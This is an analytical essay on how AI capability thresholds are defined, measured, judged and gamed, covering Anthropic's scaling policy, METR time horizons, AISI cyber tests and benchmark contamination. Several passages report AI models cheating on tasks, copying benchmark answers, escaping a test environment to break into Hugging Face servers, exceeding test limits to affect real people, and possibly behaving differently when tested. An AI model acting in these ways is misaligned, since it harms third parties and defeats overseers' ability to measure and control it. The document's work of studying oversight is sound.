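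In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for AI research had two levels. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one was a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning that effective compute (training compute adjusted for gains in efficiency) grew as much in one year as in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold from more compute, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Two years of growth at that rate would be 35², or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

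Comparing a model with a junior researcher is difficult because the job changes as researchers hand over more of their work to models. Good benchmark scores also don't establish that a model can do the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of overall capability.

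On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the entry-level threshold, but said that ruling this threshold out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it rewrote its policy, removing both the entry-level threshold and its unconditional promise to pause. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. It kept the comparison with 2018–2024 from the higher of the old thresholds but left out effective compute and the estimate of 35-fold growth.

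Readers soon pointed out that the new wording could mean either that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed or only that researchers had become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant progress as a whole. Its example was a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would make that 81-fold (9²). If AI doubled only the speed of algorithmic progress and compute grew as before, effective compute would grow 27-fold (3 × 3²). Algorithmic progress would have to be three times as fast to reach 81-fold (3 × 3³). The April version added that models would also cross the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

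The threshold also depends on what progress is compared with. In April, Anthropic used the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If chips became scarce, effective compute might grow only threefold a year without AI's help but still ninefold with it. Because 3² is 9, progress would be twice as fast with AI's help, which would count as a doubling under the April comparison. In July, Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate it had seen before AI contributed much. If that rate was ninefold a year, progress would now have to reach 81-fold a year.

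Anthropic reasoned that steady progress may stay steady even if it depends heavily on AI. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The change could soon affect a real decision. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a heavily redacted METR study found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If METR was comparing that pace with what it would have been without AI, the finding would meet the April comparison but not necessarily the July one. Either comparison requires someone to estimate how fast Anthropic would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe.

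### Measuring capability in human working time

A developer could avoid some of these arguments by setting the threshold on a numerical scale. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

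METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write the curve is

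P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If b were 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A model doesn't have an even chance on every task near its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

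Anthropic had already used human working time as a measure in its 2025 policy. If a model couldn't independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would conclude that it had reached neither of the company's AI research thresholds. Once a model could do them, full testing would begin. It was sensible to use a simpler test to decide when full testing was needed, but models soon exceeded its range. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an unofficial summary, lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released within nine months of the policy.

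METR's own tasks then became too short as well. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

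In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal also reports that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

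A threshold in hours is less precise than it looks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for 14 models changed, though METR (2026) found that most of the new values were within the old margins of error. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) also reported that capping task length at eight hours reduced the 50% horizon by 10–15%. Anyone who writes a time horizon into a policy or contract should therefore specify the set of tasks, the success rate and how cheating is treated.

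The larger problem is that the tasks cover a narrow range of work. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by orders of magnitude, and it has found that models do worse on messier work. The people it times are also new to each task, so a task it rates at two hours might take someone who knew the project much less time.

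The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model that can do a week of programming may therefore be some way from replacing a research team. The time horizon is also very weak evidence of whether the model can coach a novice through laboratory work.

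### How early to act

Even with a perfect measure, a company that waited until a model reached the dangerous level would act too late, because safeguards take time to build and the company doesn't test continuously. The safety buffer is the gap between the score at which the company acts and the level at which it expects danger.

Suppose danger begins at a time horizon of T hours. Safeguards take L months to build, tests are g months apart, and the horizon of the company's best model doubles every d months. In the worst case, the company's models pass the threshold just after a test. The company discovers this g months later and finishes its safeguards L months after that. In the meantime, the horizon has doubled (L + g)/d times. For it to have got no further than T, the company must set the threshold at

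T × 2^(−(L + g)/d)

As an illustration, let T be 160 hours, or about a month of work, with L = 6, g = 2 and d = 4. The delay is eight months, which is long enough for two doublings, so the threshold should be a quarter of 160, or 40 hours. These numbers are only for illustration, and nobody has established the time horizon at which danger begins. The formula does show which assumptions matter most:

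| Assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|
| The original example | 40 hours |
| The horizon doubles every 3.6 months instead of 4 | 34 hours |
| Tests are 6 months apart instead of 2 | 20 hours |
| Safeguards take 12 months instead of 6 | 14 hours |
| Tests are 6 months apart and safeguards take 12 months | 7 hours |

Every four months of extra delay halves the threshold. A company can therefore set a much higher threshold if it prepares safeguards in advance or tests more often. If it does neither, it needs a threshold so low that it may have to start costly protections long before a model is dangerous.

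Measurement error calls for a larger buffer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 5 to 40 hours. A company that acted whenever it couldn't rule out a 40-hour horizon would have had to act on this model, even though the best estimate was 11.3 hours. The November figures implied that even a company using only best estimates would have to act on a 40-hour threshold about now.

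The formula also assumes steady growth, but reasoning models brought a sudden jump in capability. A single new model that quadrupled the time horizon would use up the whole buffer in the example.

Anthropic's early policy had a buffer of this kind, measured in effective compute instead of hours. Its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold margin, and a fourfold increase in effective compute required a new round of testing. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic later estimated for 2018–2024, a sixfold increase takes about six months and a fourfold increase nearly five, so in the worst case the company would have had about six weeks left to build safeguards.

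Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It replaced the number with informal forecasts of how much models would improve before the next round of tests. This change was more honest about the state of the science, but it made it harder for outsiders to tell whether the buffer was large enough.

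An investor needs a margin in the opposite direction. If a product has to complete 40-hour jobs for paying customers, a milestone of a 40-hour time horizon is too low, because the model would fail half of tasks that long even under METR's tidy conditions. The investor should require a longer horizon or a higher success rate, and preferably a trial on the customers' own work.

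## Who decides that a threshold has been reached, and on what evidence?

Someone must decide what a test score means before it can trigger anything. The developer can make that judgment itself, ask an external evaluator such as METR to review its reasoning, or let a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model. A contract or law can also assign the final decision to a panel or an auditor.

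| Who judges | Access needed | Main conflict of interest | Real instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None beyond what it already has | It bears the cost if a safety trigger fires | Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its AI research threshold |
| An external evaluator | The developer's full reasoning, its internal data and staff who can answer questions | It relies on the developer for access and sometimes for permission to publish | METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report |
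| A government institute | The model with its safeguards switched off | Its government may also want the industry to grow | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| A panel or auditor | Documents, staff and models, with a legal or contractual right to them | Whoever appoints or pays it may want a particular answer | Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify any claim to have reached artificial general intelligence |

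All four must rely on the same kind of evidence, which can show that a model has a capability much more reliably than it can show that a model lacks one.

### Why failures prove so little

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who stopped after three attempts would have had about a one in three chance of seeing only failures.

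The number of failures a tester needs is easy to work out. Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten straight failures give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the success rate, because with any higher rate the tester would have seen at least one success more than 95% of the time. Thirty straight failures lower the bound to about 9.5%, and it takes 299 to get below 1%.

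Low success rates can still matter because an attacker can try again. If a model succeeds 9.5% of the time, ten independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. At 1%, the attacker needs 100 attempts for the same chance.

The number of runs isn't the main obstacle for automated tests. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, so 299 runs would cost about $50,000. AISI has also released an open-source tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are stable. But few organisations could put 299 novices through a laboratory trial.

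The bigger problem is that the bound applies only to the task, tools and budget that the tester used, so weak elicitation can make it badly misleading. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack. It will finish the attack 3.4% of the time (0.9^32), so 30 runs have about a 35% chance of producing no successes. The tester would then report an upper bound of 9.5%. If someone later gives the model better tools that raise its success rate on each step to 97%, it will finish the attack 38% of the time, which more runs with the original tools would not have revealed.

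Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk that it had greatly underestimated its models' capabilities was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

Testers can also run out of hard tasks. In June 2026, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests (METR, 2026). METR couldn't put an upper bound on the model's capabilities without building harder tasks. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results looked roughly in line with past trends. A little extra information from Anthropic supported this judgement. It may well be right, but a judgement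 about trends doesn't rule the capability out.

### The developer as judge

A developer has the best access to the evidence, but it can still miss some of it. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and reported three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that Anthropic found a fourth in August, in a set of transcripts its search had missed, while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might never have found the fourth incident if it hadn't been preparing for an outside review.

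Anthropic had already said that its judgements about the AI research threshold were becoming too subjective. It therefore promised not to rely on them alone and to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Its policy now requires broader Risk Reports covering all its deployed models. The second, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that one of its misuse filters had an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed at the time.

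A developer also controls the staff who judge whether a threshold has been reached. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI had a say in the change, though the new arrangement might work as well as the old one.

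### What METR could and could not confirm

An external evaluator can check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests.

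In October, METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case. The August Risk Report rated the July risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to its safeguards and to the training meant to align the models. This reassurance will weaken as models improve, and it depends on ruling out a capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that these might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

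METR could not confirm that the models were aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. The public could not have discovered this alone, which is a good argument for letting evaluators see unredacted reports.

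METR had much more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's opinion was only advice, and the decision remained with Anthropic.

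Outsiders can't fully check that opinion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and describe the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers were very uncertain about how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

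In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science is not yet mature enough to justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She thinks a field that relies on private judgement can't develop proper standards. METR's redacted findings are better than nothing, but other researchers can't learn much from them about how to judge the next model.

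### The UK's tests of Astra

A government institute can test a model without relying on the developer's account of it. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. After Mythos Preview completed an earlier network, The Last Ones, AISI had built a series of harder ones in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

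The Last Ones represents a weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use a route into such a network without human help.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Applied to successes, the formula for failures puts the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate at 78%. Twelve failures out of 12 would only show that a model's success rate was probably below 22%.

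Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Now that both models pass every time, Zero Energy can't show whether a later model is better.

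The results have important limits. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate for measuring capability, but the results therefore show little about what someone could do with the public versions. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI had not yet tested other companies' latest models on Zero Energy.

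There are two routes to OpenAI's Critical threshold. Zero Energy is a reasonable test of the first, new kinds of attack on hardened targets, although a real target would usually have defenders. Success on a single simulated network is much weaker evidence for the second, which requires finding unknown flaws in many real systems. OpenAI had rated both models Critical after its own assessment, and AISI considered that the results of its tests supported that rating.

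A private evaluator's results for GPT-6 Astra look less dramatic. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tests on real software and hardware, at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On AISI's network, the success rate went from zero to 100% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On Irregular's medium and hard tasks it roughly doubled, and neither model solved the hardest tasks. These results are compatible because the tasks differ, but they could lead to opposite decisions if a threshold required success on "the hardest available test". A policy should name the test, or at least specify who chooses it.

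The access that makes these tests informative also makes them dangerous. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examines an earlier test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is. An institute that tests for dangerous capabilities therefore needs very strong containment.

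Unlike a developer, AISI doesn't profit from a model's release, which is a big advantage. But it is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also wants the country's AI industry to grow. AISI's findings on Astra did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR's published conditions show how much a developer can control. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could run a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, which removes one conflict of interest, but it could edit the text before METR approved the final version. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no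 redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

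The social ties are a weakness, but METR has still published findings that Anthropic would not have wanted, including the possibility that its models had crossed a threshold. Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could withdraw METR's access if it disliked the findings, so METR has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

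Evaluators also need AI companies' employees to feel able to speak to them. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

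OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but didn't specify what they had done.

The researchers give a different account in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had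 discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint about how the researchers handled information even if their contact with METR was authorised. But employees who can't work out what the three did wrong may now tell evaluators less than they are allowed to. A developer could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, what staff may share and who settles disputes about it. Without protection like this, an evaluator may not find out which documents or test results to ask for.

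### Who could give a binding ruling?

A panel or auditor with a legal right to information would depend much less on the developer's goodwill. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, but an auditor who checks whether a company followed its policy doesn't necessarily decide whether a model has reached a threshold. To decide that, the auditor would also need the power to overrule the company's interpretation of the evidence.

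In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a role in governing the company, the power to request external reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This makes it harder for managers to pick a sympathetic reviewer. But the power comes from the company's own policy, which it revised again a month later, and a reviewer's conclusions don't bind Anthropic.

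There are also few qualified people to do the work. The same small non-profit, METR, appears in most of the cases so far. In 2026, it reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and investigated the Hugging Face incident. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of AI agents escaping human control inside four companies. METR's staff also spent three weeks each looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems for monitoring AI agents, and found new ones at both.

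A shortage of independent experts may limit auditors more than money does. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But people who understand frontier models well enough to challenge a developer often have friends or former colleagues at these companies, so strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool. Auditors also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

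Regulators can start using auditors before the science is settled. An auditor could already check how many times a developer ran a test, which tools the model had and whether the developer reported every result. METR's discovery of the miscounted survey answer shows that such checks can catch errors. A claim that a model has doubled the pace of AI research is much harder to audit, and two competent auditors with the same evidence might disagree about it.

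## How can a milestone be gamed or met in name only?

Competent people can interpret the same evidence differently, and it is tempting to choose the interpretation that benefits them. A developer has reason to exaggerate a system's capabilities when meeting a milestone releases money, and to understate them when meeting it brings duties.

The same company can have reasons to want both high and low scores. A high coding score attracts customers and investors, but OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, where strong results can lead to costly safeguards. A company in this position can give a model its best tools and many attempts for the launch announcement, use a plainer setup for the safety test, and report both results accurately.

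### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety framework. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published the same day as the new framework in February 2026, explains how the old one affected the company's judgement. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed either of two high thresholds, one for weapons and one for AI research, the old framework would have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky thought this could badly damage the company and do the public little good.

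He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. But he writes that he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

This is unusually direct evidence, because few people inside AI companies describe such pressure in public. But Karnofsky had argued for about a year that Anthropic should drop the commitments that caused it, so the account supports his own case. He is also an insider when he judges that the calls were reasonable. He could easily be right about both the pressure and the calls, because when the evidence is unclear, a company can settle every close question in its own favour without any one call looking unreasonable.

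Karnofsky also warns that staff who find a rule unreasonable may work hard to meet its wording while ignoring its purpose. The wording can leave a lot of room for this. Anthropic employees disagreed about whether the company's 2025 security standard covered theft by sophisticated colleagues with authorised access to a model's weights. Karnofsky believes Anthropic probably met the easier reading, which excluded such theft, even without one of its main new measures, a limit on how fast data can leave its systems.

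His answer was to remove the automatic pause, which he expects will make it easier for Anthropic to be honest about risk. He is probably right, since a company has little reason to cheat on a threshold that commits it to nothing. But the company also has little reason to act when it reaches such a threshold, which is a serious drawback.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. People now use Goodhart's law more broadly to mean that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

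**Regressional.** Every test score contains some error, so anyone who picks the highest score also picks favourable error. In the simplest model,

M = G + e

where M is the measured score, G is the true ability and e is random error. If G and e both follow a normal distribution and the average error is zero, the best estimate of the true ability behind a score is

average + r × (M − average)

where r is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model, their average score is 50, and half of the variation is error. The version that scores 90 then has an expected true ability of only 70. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this, unless the measure is perfect.

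The damage depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that normally distributed errors have only a weak effect, so a higher score still means a better model on average. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in ability, higher scores among the top scorers can go with lower ability.

An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. The bar exam's designers had only seen human candidates. Among people, passing is a fair sign that someone can do legal work, partly because anyone who passes can also remember earlier conversations with clients. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam in 2023 by drawing on far more text than any person could read, but it had no such memory.

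A measure can fail for a **causal** reason when it rewards something that accompanies quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so an automated scorer learns to reward length. A developer that trains a model against this scorer gets longer answers that are no better.

**Adversarial** gaming occurs when someone whose goals differ from the tester's, which could be the developer or the model itself, deliberately exploits the measure. This was not expected in the 2022 paper's own experiments, because the models were too weak to manipulate a score. By 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied answers from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI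 finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

These forms often occur together. An investor who pays for the highest benchmark score selects for lucky results and gives the developer a reason to train for the benchmark and look for loopholes in it.

### When the answers leak

Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, which may include the questions and answers of a public benchmark. Researchers call this contamination. It raises the score without improving the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure, and it can happen unintentionally.

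SWE-bench Verified is the clearest recent case. Its 500 tasks come from real bugs in open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the bug and the code from that time, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI released it in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, with three engineers checking each one. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

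In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, with up to 15 turns to draw out details that a model could know only from having seen the task before. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's reference number.

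This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. As a rough indication, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone, worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some of those 31 successes may have been good guesses, but an investor who had promised to pay when a model reached 80% would have had no way to tell which ones.

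### Broken questions

OpenAI also found that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4%, or about 82. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. The faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that honestly solved every other task would have scored about 84%.

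OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an outside audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. The auditor had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

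If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI's figures indicate, a model can earn at most 70% from the sound ones. The top model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests loose enough to pass an incomplete fix, and the model might have guessed or remembered details that other tasks left out. The broken tasks therefore raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others, so nobody could correct it by adding or subtracting a few points.

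Mathematics benchmarks have had similar trouble. FrontierMath contains very hard, mostly unpublished problems written by mathematicians for Epoch AI. After an early second review of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

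Older tests still contain mistakes too. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models on 5,406 of its questions and examined 69 disputed answers. The official answer was wrong in 63 cases, just over 1% of the 5,406 questions. That is too few to matter for most purposes, but enough to decide whether a contract pays if it requires a score of 95% and the model scores 94.5%.

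### Choosing which result to publish

Developers can also raise a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, rates models using votes from users, who put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some companies could test several versions privately without having to publish every score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

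To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. That difference is well within the margins of error, so a developer that could discard the lower rating would gain from luck alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them, though the margins of error again overlapped.

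Many attempts make luck much more important. Suppose a model that isn't good enough still has a 5% chance of passing a test. If a developer tries N versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^N

A developer can test several versions of a model and report only the best result. If each version independently has a 5% chance of meeting the milestone, the chance that at least one does is 14% for three versions and 75% for 27. Versions of a model resemble one another, so the true figure would usually be lower. A developer that wants to stay below a safety threshold can instead report the weakest result.

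Companies with many models on the Arena also receive more of its users' questions, which they can train on. Singh and colleagues tested the effect by raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. The paper's lead authors work at Cohere, which disclosed that it competes with the companies that benefited. The experiments with Cohere's own models are still good evidence that the rules rewarded extra attempts.

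### Does the test measure the right thing?

Even an honest score on an error-free test can mislead if the test doesn't measure the capability the milestone is meant to track. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences, with 29 experts judging how well each supported its claims. About 78% defined what they meant to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

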